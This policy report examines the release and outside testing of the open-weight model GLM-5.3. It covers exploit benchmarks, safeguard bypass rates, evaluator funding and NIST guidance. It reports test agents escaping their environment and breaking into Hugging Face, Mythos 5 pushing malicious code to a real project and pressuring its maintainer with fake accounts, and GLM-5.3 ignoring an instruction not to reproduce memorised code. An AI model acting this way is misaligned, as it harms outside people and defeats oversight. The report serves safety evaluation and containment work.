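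In Anthropic's assessment, which followed on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In an exploit-writing test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. That gap could easily be chance, since Anthropic would have needed about 2,200 attempts per model for a two-point difference to be statistically significant.

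Anthropic also reported that the smaller Flash version had built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This figure comes from the French news site Le Fil IA (2026), where AI agents write and publish articles without human review, so it may be inaccurate.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had restricted its own comparable model, so it gains if readers conclude that Z.ai was reckless. Government tests support Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 is good at writing exploits. Its comparison of safeguards is harder to rely on, because it was testing its own products against a rival's. The bypass rate also matters less for an open-weight model, since users can download a copy with the refusals removed. The rate mainly shows that a novice would not need such a copy.

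In late October, Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, reported how the model performed in 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. Irregular used the weights as Z.ai had released them. The model never refused, and it completed three of the attacks at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten attacks in a similar but not identical test.

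Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can spot what the researchers changed. Most real flaws are part of the original, so memory would help an attacker much less, and the test with planted flaws probably overstates the model's ability to find real ones. In a separate test, the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did.

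### Japan's failed first run

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, published the last of the four assessments on 30 October. In its first attempt to run ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 that the older GLM-5.2 had scored. This result nearly led the institute to the wrong conclusion.

The institute read the logs and found that the model had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so the model might have written working exploits without submitting them. The logs contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of the exchanges. The institute then changed three settings that control whether the program turns on the model's reasoning mode and gives the model its earlier reasoning at each step. It ran both GLM models again with the new settings.

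| Model | Average out of 16 | As a percentage | Tasks reaching the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, first run | 0.61 | 3.8% | not given |
| GLM-5.3, new settings | 8.34 | 52.1% | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, new settings | 3.37 | 21.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 32.6% | 1 |

To reach the top level, a model has to control which instruction the program runs next or make it run code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.3 ran its own code on seven of its eight tasks. In July, Kimi K3 did not do this on any of the 41 tasks, which was the main reason for thinking it gave novices little extra help.

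Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, but it may have used different methods for the two. The institute's rerun found a gap of 31 points with identical settings, which removes most of the doubt that the improvement is real. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is weaker because the institute did not rerun that model with the new settings.

The institute allowed one attempt at each task and cannot tell which of the three changes caused the difference in results. It also tested the V8 engine without the sandbox that limits what a compromised browser can reach, so the seven successes do not show that the model could take over somebody's computer. The flaws are public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included some of the answers.

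### What the two weeks achieved

The delay gave Z.ai's partners time to use the model before anyone could download it, and everyone else learned from the delay that a strong open-weight hacking model was coming.

The safety work did not reduce the model's ability to write exploits by any amount outsiders could detect. Z.ai announced a score of 54.4% before the work ended, and testers later measured 52% and 61% on the published weights with slightly different methods. The safeguards in those weights were still easy to bypass. They may have been even weaker on 14 August, but the model card contains no results for refusals or tampering, so nobody outside the company can tell what the work changed.

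Z.ai had acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people would modify or use the model once the weights were public. The limits on sensitive functions therefore lasted at most 14 days for anyone able to run the model.

Two weeks is also short for defenders. Software companies have to write and test a fix for each flaw, and then their customers have to install it. The delay before customers install a published fix is dangerous because models can work backwards from the fix to an exploit, as GLM-5.3 later did with Firefox updates. Chmura had expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase for this reason. Defenders in Project Glasswing had longer, with access to Mythos Preview for up to 143 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, but a hospital outside the programme benefited only from fixes that others made.

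A better condition for release would be that software makers have fixed the most serious flaws the model found and that users have had, say, 30 days to install the fixes. Some makers will never respond, so the developer would also need to set a date after which it stops waiting.

### How long assessments took

The table counts the days from public weights to a published assessment. For GLM-5.3, adding 14 gives the delay from the announcement.

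| Model and date of weights | Assessment | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (planned) | UK AISI and CAISI | −4 |
| GLM-5.3, 28 August | CAISI, 17 September | 20 |
| GLM-5.3, 28 August | Anthropic, 29 September | 32 |
| GLM-5.3, 28 August | Irregular, reported 29 October | 62 at most |
| GLM-5.3, 28 August | Japan, 30 October | 63 |
| GLM-5.2, 16 June | CAISI, 17 July | 31 |
| GLM-5.2, 16 June | Japan, 2 October | 108 |
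| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | UK AISI, by 5 December | 31 at most |

Kimi K3 is the exception because Moonshot let the two government bodies test it on hosted machines before publishing the weights. Four days was too short for anyone to fix much software, but people who planned to use the model or defend against it could read an independent result before the weights came out, and Moonshot could still have changed its mind about releasing them. In return, the testers had to accept the limits of hosted testing.

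Z.ai could have had a similar result by extending its hold slightly, to three weeks. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. If it had received them on 14 August and worked at the same speed, it would have published on 3 September, six days after the actual release. Z.ai, a Chinese company, would have had to be willing to give its weights to an American government body. Hosted access, as with Kimi K3, might have been easier to agree on.

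Some of the delay comes after testing. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July and NIST (2026) released the results on 17 July, so review and publication took nine of the 31 days. When testers find a dangerous ability in weights that are already public, they could send the main result to software makers at once and publish the full assessment later.

An assessment can mislead if a newer model is released before the results are published. On 2 October, Japan's institute reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, but the weights of GLM-5.3 had already been public for five weeks when it reported. The institute recognised the problem and tested the newer model within the month.

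### Leaving room for improvement

Users keep finding ways to get more out of published weights, so a limit on the score at release has to sit below the level that would be dangerous:

highest acceptable score = dangerous score − expected improvement

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are a rare chance to measure the last term, because Z.ai built both on the same base model. If an evaluator in June 2026 had considered 40% on ExploitBench dangerous and allowed 10 points for improvement, the limit would have been 30%, and GLM-5.2 would have passed with 21%. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a version with more training, 59 days later, and it scored 52% in the Japanese test. To allow for that improvement, the evaluator would have needed a margin of 31 points and a limit of 9%.

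Few criminals could repeat Z.ai's training, so a 31-point margin is too cautious for a threat limited to small groups. But another AI company could repeat it and publish the improved model for everyone. The margin should therefore account for both the attacker who will use the model and the most capable group likely to share an improved version.

Malicious fine-tuning lets evaluators measure part of this improvement. The margin then has to cover only what a larger budget, better tools or a new training method might add. It should not have to cover mistakes in the set-up. An evaluator who trusted Japan's first score of 3.8% would have cleared GLM-5.3 under almost any limit, so evaluators need to check the logs before comparing a score with the limit.

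### The dispute over cyber-capable weights

Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to it in a post and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells access to closed-weight models, so Brockman has a commercial reason to worry about free ones.

Security specialists without that interest have made a similar case. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back organised cybercrime, which already has brokers, payment services and marketplaces. A model that criminals run privately could help at many stages. One person could supervise several hacking agents as they break into networks and spread through them. On this view, a model that writes mediocre exploits can still do a lot of damage by lowering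 criminals' costs for everything else.

There are early signs of such use. In the week of the GLM-5.3 announcement, researchers at the company Dream reported that an automated attack on Taiwan's government had used open-source AI agents. Japan's institute mentions a reported case in which attackers ran an open-weight model on cloud machines they had hijacked. Neither report shows how much the attackers would have achieved without AI.

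Sceptics think the alarm goes too far. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points to Kimi K3, which never ran code of its choice on ExploitBench. This argument was reasonable in August, but GLM-5.3's seven successes have since weakened it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts how others accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview, partly because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. But experience with GPT-5.5 is a poor guide to open weights, because OpenAI can filter requests and ban accounts.

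The main argument for publication is that it helps defenders. Z.ai said that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces." The best example came a few weeks before Brockman's post, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in because the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. Safeguards that filter requests by subject can block a victim as well as an attacker, and a small organisation may not qualify for a programme like Project Glasswing.

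Defenders can get some of these benefits without the weights. Z.ai was already scanning code through OpenVuln during the two-week hold. But some organisations cannot use a hosted service because they cannot send private code or evidence of a break-in to an outside company, especially one in another country. These benefits justify publishing the weights at some point, but they do not explain why GLM-5.3 had to come out before any independent body had reported on it. Extending the hold by a week would have harmed defenders very little, since GLM-5.2 was already free to download.

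A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, rejects the effort to keep such models from attackers as "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and focus on securing government and private systems. That prediction has already partly come true, since Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 in UK AISI's December tests, although it would not fit on an ordinary desktop. But securing systems takes months or years, so the argument is also a reason to value limits that attackers eventually get around, because the delay can give a hospital, for example, time to replace old software.

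### What can be seen after release

CAISI's NIST AI 800-4 is about monitoring AI systems after deployment. NIST describes it as a collection of findings on current practices and challenges, drawn from practitioner workshops and a systematic review of research. It can help evaluators decide what to monitor, but they have to adapt it to open-weight models. This is because monitoring normally depends on records kept by the system's operator, and an open-weight model may have thousands of operators with no duty to share their records.

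| Sign | Who can see it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Model-sharing sites | Copies passed on privately; what people do with them |
| Public derivatives | Anyone | Versions that nobody uploads or labels |
| Requests to hosted copies | The hosting company | Everything on private machines |
| Attacks | Victims, security companies, police | Attacks nobody notices; often, which model helped |

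In early September, when the full weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for little more than a week, its Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads over the previous month. One company's servers can download the same files many times, so this is not a count of people, but the weights had already spread too widely to be recalled.

The page also listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised ones, which store the weights at lower precision. GLM-5.3 needs about 1,500 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but about 380 at 4 bits. Compressed versions may be more important than fine-tuned ones at first, because they let more people run the model. Evaluators should check how much ability the compressed versions keep. Le Fil IA reported that versions with their restrictions removed were also circulating by the end of September, so a low count of fine-tuned versions in the first days is not very reassuring.

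Evaluators could search model-sharing sites every week for new derivatives, run a short automated test on the popular ones, and run the full tests on any that score unusually well. Hosting companies could also report attempted misuse without identifying customers. For private copies, evaluators can only look for traces in actual attacks.

### When to test again

Japan's institute warns that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that the model lacks it, since attackers can change the tools, the information and the method. An assessment should therefore say in advance which events would reopen it:

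- a new agent program or setting raises the model's score on a sample of tasks by more than chance would explain;
- somebody publishes a derivative that beats the original on a relevant test;
- a compressed version halves the hardware needed and keeps most of the ability;
- a new method makes tampering much cheaper than the original test assumed;
- investigators connect the model with an attack that the tests suggested it could not carry out.

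The retest can be limited to the results that the event puts in doubt. For example, a better agent program calls for new cyber tests on the same weights, while a cheaper way to add knowledge calls for another round of malicious fine-tuning. If the original result was close to the limit, even a small improvement should trigger a retest.

Some improvements leave no public sign, so evaluators should also retest the strongest models at fixed intervals. The computing cost is manageable for a single benchmark. Japan's run of all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679 in model fees and took about 74 hours of recorded running time. Four runs a year would cost about $2,700, and staff would also need time to check the logs. Evaluators should keep using the old set-up alongside any new one, because otherwise they could not tell whether a higher score came from the derivative or from better tools.

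Although it cannot undo the release, a retest months later can show defenders that their estimate of the threat is out of date and stop the developer from using the old result to justify publishing the next model.

### When a released model proves dangerous

The companies that run or distribute the model can act fastest, by withdrawing it, filtering requests or checking who their customers are. Most people who want to use GLM-5.3 need a hosting company, because the model takes up about 750 gigabytes even at 8 bits per weight. These measures would therefore stop many novices within days, but a professional group could rent unmonitored machines and load its own copy.

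Model-sharing sites can remove the weights and any versions modified to stop the model refusing requests. This makes copies harder to find but does not affect those already downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version, which will help honest users who update. It can also hold back a stronger successor until it knows what went wrong.

For cyber risks, defenders can also use the test results to decide what to repair first. Security teams usually rank flaws by technical severity, evidence that attackers are already exploiting them, and the estimated chance that attackers soon will. Japan's institute proposes also considering what AI models have managed to do with each flaw, an approach it calls AI-MEVIS. A team would read the submitted exploit and the logs to confirm which weakness the model used. It would then check whether its organisation runs the affected version, whether outsiders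 can reach it and whether the fix is in place. The institute has not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions, and it warns against postponing a repair just because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

The police can act against the rest of the attacker's operation. A group with a capable model still needs servers, stolen passwords and a way to collect money, and investigators can go after all of these without knowing which model it uses. Operation Endgame, for example, a joint campaign by several countries' police forces, recently disrupted SocGholish, a criminal network that used hacked websites to spread malware disguised as software updates.

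If a released model gave dangerous help with biology, there would be fewer ways to limit the harm than with hacking, because a software update can't protect people from a pathogen. Governments could tighten checks on people who order synthetic DNA or laboratory equipment, and prepare tests, vaccines and treatments. Those measures take far longer than updating a browser, so the safety margin required before release should be wider for biology than for hacking.

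## What evaluators need: money, staff, computing and access

A full assessment takes security and biology specialists, engineers who can run a very large model, and enough computing power to repeat the tests on modified copies. The biggest AI companies have all of these, but most outside evaluators do not. Even the British and American government bodies differ greatly in size.

### Government budgets and staff

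Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 financial year (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). For 2027, NIST requested $27 million, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase (*Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*). In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put the request at $28 million. In November, after the new financial year had begun, ABC News still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

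UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which plans to spend £60 million on the institute's research and development in 2026–27, £9 million less than the year before (DSIT, 2026). The £60 million is about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound, or eight times the American centre's allocation.

| | CAISI / CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest annual budget | $10 million | £60 million (about $80 million) |
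| Direction | Request for $27 million in 2027 | Down 13% on the year before |
| Staff | Some of NIST's 93 AI posts | More than 100 technical staff |

The staff figures are hard to compare because the 93 posts cover all of NIST's AI work. The 2027 request would add 34 posts, including five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cybersecurity, on salaries of $143,913 or $169,279. None of the 34 job titles mentions biology. Pay and benefits would take about a third of the $16 million increase, and much of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and utilities.

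The centre is also short of leaders. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director. They may continue to work on evaluations there, but the centre is small enough that losing them will matter.

The think tank IFP estimated what CAISI would need by pricing each task that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave it. A limited centre that ran its core tests on new models would cost $26 million a year, and one that did all the tasks would cost $84 million. Of the $84 million, $24.6 million is for building tests and $13.7 million is for running them and monitoring the field. Most of the rest is for standards work, coordination with industry, support staff and computing. An evaluator with a narrower remit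 could therefore need much less.

NIST prepared its $27 million request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, so the request doesn't reflect the jump in cyber ability that those models showed. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's share of government spending, but this is a poor guide to need because testing GLM-5.3 costs about the same in either country.

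Politicians of both parties seem to want a larger centre but haven't agreed on how much to fund it. In January, Kratsios told a House hearing that "CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June, the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill that would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, less than the administration had requested. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that level insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

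### How many models the budget covers

At least five major open-weight models came out in 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers also released smaller versions, such as GLM-5.3 Flash. NIST lists assessments of the first four models, including a joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. UK AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro.

NIST expects to publish four evaluations in 2027 without a funding increase. With the increase, it expects to publish eight, rising to 12 a year by 2029. These targets cover frontier models in general, so some of the evaluations will be of American closed-weight models.

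CAISI has published nearly enough reports to keep pace with the main releases, but the shortage of resources shows in the lack of tests on modified models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its model-level safeguards in place, and it tested Kimi K3 before anyone outside Moonshot had weights to modify. A bigger budget would do more good if it paid for tampering tests on four models than for eight reports on unmodified ones.

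### Finding somewhere to run the models

Early in 2026, NIST published a notice asking which companies could host open-weight models for CAISI. Hansen, writing for the news site MeriTalk, quotes its explanation that CAISI "requires access to open-weight AI model hosting and inference services". Inference means running a finished model, as opposed to training it. According to CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a supplier would have to:

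- host newly released models quickly and offer a broad library of others;
- show that its copies give accurate results;
- add capacity automatically as demand rises, and stay online reliably;
- keep no record of what CAISI sends or receives;
- charge in line with the industry.

Each requirement addresses a way a test can go wrong. A badly configured copy can make a strong model look weak, as happened in Japan's first run of GLM-5.3. A supplier that kept records would have CAISI's private test questions.

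The notice was a market survey. NIST expected to ask for bids by the end of March and possibly award a contract by the end of June. The notice shows that CAISI still lacked a dependable way to run large open-weight models at short notice, more than two years after it was founded as the US AI Safety Institute. The gap had narrowed by July, when CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on cloud servers it controlled.

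A hosting contract of this kind would not cover tampering tests. Fine-tuning a large model takes several times as many chips as running it, and a commercial host may not want a model deliberately made harmful on its machines. Evaluators need a separate arrangement for these tests, preferably on hardware they don't share with other customers.

### What one full assessment costs

The example below estimates the cost of assessing a model about the size of GLM-5.3, with 750 billion parameters. The evaluators test three versions: as released, with refusals removed, and after training for a dangerous task. All quantities are assumptions unless the text gives a source.

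**Hosting.** At 16 bits per weight the model takes up 1,500 gigabytes. Two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each have about 2,250 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for the text the model is working on. Renting 16 chips for eight weeks at $3 per chip-hour costs

16 × 24 × 56 × $3 ≈ $65,000.

**Benchmark runs.** Each of the three versions makes 100 attempts at a simulated network, with 100 million tokens per attempt, or 30 billion tokens in all. Agents mostly reread earlier text, which takes little computing, so this estimate assumes that the model writes only 5% of these tokens, or 1.5 billion. If the two servers together write 1,000 tokens per second, the work takes 417 of the 1,344 hours available and costs $67 per attempt. UK AISI estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, so the assumptions are at least in the right range.

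At the price Japan's institute paid, three runs of ExploitBench on each version would cost about $6,100, equivalent to another 127 hours. That would leave about 800 hours for other benchmarks, trying out settings and repeating failed runs.

**Fine-tuning attacks.** Assume that each attack uses 300 million tokens, as in *Deep Ignorance*, and updates every parameter:

6 × 750 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.35 × 10²¹ operations.

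One training run takes about 940 chip-hours and costs $2,800 if the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. The evaluators make five runs on harmful data and five on harmless data, plus short trials equivalent to two more runs, for a total of $34,000. The figure is probably too high for models that use only some of their weights for each token. The evaluators can't train the model on the 16 chips they already have, because ordinary training stores about 16 bytes for every weight, or 12,000 gigabytes in total, which would fill at least 86 H200s.

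**Staff.** Ten people work for eight weeks: three engineers, two evaluation scientists, two security specialists, two biologists and one expert in training models. IFP puts the cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads.

| Item | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting and benchmark runs | 16 chips for eight weeks at $3 an hour | $65,000 |
| Fine-tuning attacks | 12 runs of 300 million tokens | $34,000 |
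| Hazardous training data and outside experts | A rough allowance | $100,000 |
| Staff | Ten people for eight weeks at $350,000 a year | $538,000 |
| **Total** | | **$737,000** |
| Malicious fine-tuning by a well-funded attacker | The $1 million computing budget OpenAI assumed | $1,000,000 |
| **Total with well-funded attacker** | | **$1,737,000** |

These totals leave out an uplift study with human participants, the construction of a new cyber range, and any secure building the work requires.

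Staff account for almost three-quarters of the smaller total and computing for about 13%. When evaluators imitate an attacker with $1 million to spend, computing rises to 63% of the total. Whether an evaluator runs short of staff or computing therefore depends on which attacker it imitates. IFP's $84 million budget includes about $5.7 million a year for computing, enough for five of the larger assessments and little else.

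The network tests could also cost far more than the amount in the table. In July, UK AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper ones can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If scores were still rising at 100 million tokens and the evaluators raised the limit to a billion, the network attempts would cost $200,000 instead of $20,000. They would also need three times the hours available on the two servers.

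Even so, the price of one assessment is modest. CAISI's $11 million base funding would pay for about 15 smaller assessments or six larger ones, if it spent the money on nothing else. Recruitment probably limits the number of assessments more than money does. One team of ten could complete at most six such assessments a year, and its two biologists and two security specialists would have no time left to design new tests.

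### What outsiders can test and what they cannot

Anyone with the money can run this assessment on an open-weight model without asking its developer, whereas even the government needs permission to run it on a closed-weight model. In March, NIST (2026) described agreements with three frontier developers that gave CAISI access to models before and after release. The developers also waived their terms of service so that CAISI could jailbreak the models and probe for security flaws. Evaluators who download open weights don't need this waiver, and they can inspect, fine-tune and share the model.

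Access before release is still the main thing that evaluators can get only from the developer. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* explains that companies work with CAISI voluntarily. Evaluators cannot run tampering tests through hosted access, which is the kind Moonshot allowed for Kimi K3.

Software for analysing data without handing it over might offer a compromise. In principle, it could let a developer keep its weights on its own machines while the evaluator kept its questions secret, and even let the evaluator run an agreed fine-tuning attack on weights it never sees. Both would have to trust the software, and the developer could still refuse to run a test. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software of this kind.

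The published weights also don't include a record of the training data. Without one, evaluators can only estimate contamination (how much test material the model was trained on), and they can't check a developer's claim that it filtered out dangerous documents. A developer could let an outside auditor search the data for known test questions and hazardous papers without publishing the data.

Some of the knowledge evaluators need is hazardous or secret. To judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work, an evaluator needs someone who knows how such work succeeds and fails. Part of what governments know about weapons is classified, so an academic team may not realise that an answer supplies a missing step. CAISI leads a group called TRAINS that brings in experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.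 NIST also lists agreements with partners including RAND, Carnegie Mellon and SecureBio that give CAISI access to private benchmarks.

This suggests dividing the work between outside groups and governments. Outside groups can do most of the cyber testing and nearly all the research on tampering, because these tasks need no secret knowledge and others can check the results. Governments should concentrate on chemical, biological and nuclear risks and on negotiating early access. They could publish a conclusion and a level of confidence even when they have to withhold the evidence.

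### Who pays independent evaluators

A developer that hires an evaluator usually chooses the evaluator, sets the scope and decides what becomes public. An evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. Funding evaluators through donations avoids some of this pressure. METR, for example, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits, which a company can also withdraw.

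Developers have less control over the testing of open-weight models, because evaluators don't need a contract to test them. But competitors with their own interests can also test them, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. Someone still has to pay the $737,000, and a university department is unlikely to have that much for each new release.

Evidence from another field shows that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

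In a similar system for AI, developers would pay into a common fund, a separate body would choose the evaluator, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. The evaluator would publish its findings whether or not the developer liked them, after a short delay to remove details useful to attackers. This could work for American companies, but Chinese developers would probably not contribute to an American or British fund. Public money or donations would therefore have to pay for testing their models, which currently matter most.

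Government bodies can face the same conflict. IFP supports a bill, the EPIC Act, that would create a foundation through which companies and charities could fund NIST projects, including some at the centre. The money could pay for fellowships and joint research that NIST struggles to arrange on its own. But if it paid for evaluations, the companies being tested would be funding their evaluator. Congress could avoid this by paying for evaluations entirely from public funds and keeping donations for training and recruitment. Separately, OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money, according to ABC News.

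### Legal protection for good-faith research

Researchers who test closed-weight models can lose their accounts or face legal threats for breaking rules written to stop misuse. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two commitments. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour protects these researchers' accounts from suspension.

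A developer's promise not to suspend researchers' accounts matters much less for open-weight models, because someone who runs the model at home has no account to lose. A promise not to sue still has some value, because a licence can restrict how people use the weights. But a developer's promise can't protect anyone from criminal law. Generating child sexual abuse images is generally illegal, even to test a safeguard, and a researcher who publishes a working exploit or a method for making a pathogen more dangerous may also face prosecution. Evaluators working on such risks need written authorisation from a government, with clear limits on what they may produce, store and share.

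Reporting a flaw is harder when the weights are open. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect researchers, and a way to pass each report to every organisation it may affect. The developer of a closed-weight model can fix the service, but the developer of an open-weight model can't correct copies that others hold. Reports on open-weight models should therefore also go to hosting companies, model-sharing sites and the makers of popular derivatives. Roll Call reported that one of the bills the House science committee advanced in June would have NIST set up a voluntary programme to track AI flaws. Such a programme could maintain the list of organisations to notify.

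### Keeping the tests contained

A cyber test gives a capable agent hacking tools and asks it to attack something, so a mistake in the set-up can affect people outside the test. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute says no harm resulted. When it later replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent.

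Evaluators often remove safeguards when they test open-weight models, and there may be nobody outside their own team monitoring the test. If a self-hosted agent leaves its test network, only the evaluator's monitoring and shutdown controls are available to detect and stop it.

In October 2026, the US government published ten voluntary practices for such cases. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and that breach the limits on its task or human oversight of it. The practices fall into five stages:

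- **Prepare:** build technical controls and train staff to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work and are secure.
- **Respond:** preserve evidence and shut down the activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before restarting any agent.
- **Report:** contact the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

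The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Cyber-range tests fit that description, even when a small non-profit runs them. A separate NIST workshop in May, with more than 400 participants, found that developers, deployers and users still need clearer responsibilities when something goes wrong (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). With a self-hosted open-weight model, the evaluator runs the system, so it should plan to handle an incident without the developer's help.

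For most cyber tests, evaluators can block all outside connections and give the agent local copies of the software and documents it needs. If a worst-case test requires the live internet, someone who can cut the connection should be on duty, and the system should block messages, uploads and new accounts by default. Evaluators should also protect tampered weights with measures such as encrypted storage and a record of everyone who has access. The worked example leaves out the cost of these precautions, which a funder should pay before the first run.

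## Turning test practice into standards

Developers and evaluators can mostly choose which of these tests to run and how much to report. They have less choice once official guidance, a formal standard, a customer's contract or a law makes a practice the norm.

### From draft to rule

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report written for NIST, defines a standard in the usual international way, as a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. NIST's documents on AI testing are not yet standards in this sense. NIST normally publishes a draft, invites comments, revises the text and issues final guidance. A standards body may then build on that guidance, and a full international standard often takes about three years.

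Guidance can also become binding without becoming a consensus standard. For example, NIST wrote SP 800-171 as guidance on protecting sensitive government information, and the Pentagon then made compliance a condition of its contracts with suppliers.

| Document | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Managing misuse risk | Second draft; comments closed March 2025 |
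| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | First draft; comments closed March 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for test scores | Published February 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Monitoring after deployment | Published as findings, not instructions |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Uplift studies | First draft; comments open |
| EU Code of Practice | Duties of general-purpose AI developers | Final since July 2025; a voluntary way to comply with a law |
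| US early-access framework | Cyber tests before release | Finished August 2026; unpublished |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How organisations manage AI | Consensus standard since 2023 |

NIST's uplift guidance matters most for open weights but is the least finished. NIST opened it for comment only on 24 November. AITE, which Kelley (2026) reported on in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, is a testing programme and does not set rules for anyone else's tests.

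### What NIST AI 800-1 contains

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISSI was then called, published the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 in January 2025. It is voluntary guidance on deliberate misuse, mainly for the companies that first develop a model, and it has seven objectives:

1. Identify possible misuse before training the model, using evidence from similar models already in use.
2. Plan how to manage the risk, including what to do if safeguards turn out to be inadequate.
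3. Protect the weights from theft, where theft would add to the risk.
4. Measure the risk with capability tests and red-teaming.
5. Add safeguards, then decide whether and how to release the model.
6. Monitor the released model for misuse and respond to it.
7. Publish how the developer manages misuse risk, and report incidents.

The 20 practices under these objectives each come with recommendations and a list of documents that would show what the developer did. These lists are the part closest to a usable standard. An outsider can check whether a developer has described a test in enough detail for others to repeat it, but can hardly check whether the developer "considered" a wider margin of safety.

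An appendix on chemical and biological misuse describes three non-state attackers: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with PhD-level expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It does not include a computing budget for each attacker to modify a model. With those budgets, evaluators could turn the descriptions into tampering tests.

### Before the weights go out

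Several recommendations in the second draft apply to a developer that plans to publish weights. Testers should get the best performance they can out of the model, using better prompts, software tools and fine-tuning. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for the difference. Red teams should consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to the weights, and test the model with and without its safeguards.

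The developer should then consider offering the model through an API first to learn about its effects. Once the weights are widely available, the developer can do little to reverse the release. It should also consider leaving a margin of safety for what attackers may learn later, with a wider margin for severe or uncertain harms. If it cannot manage the risk adequately, it should decide whether to change or delay the release.

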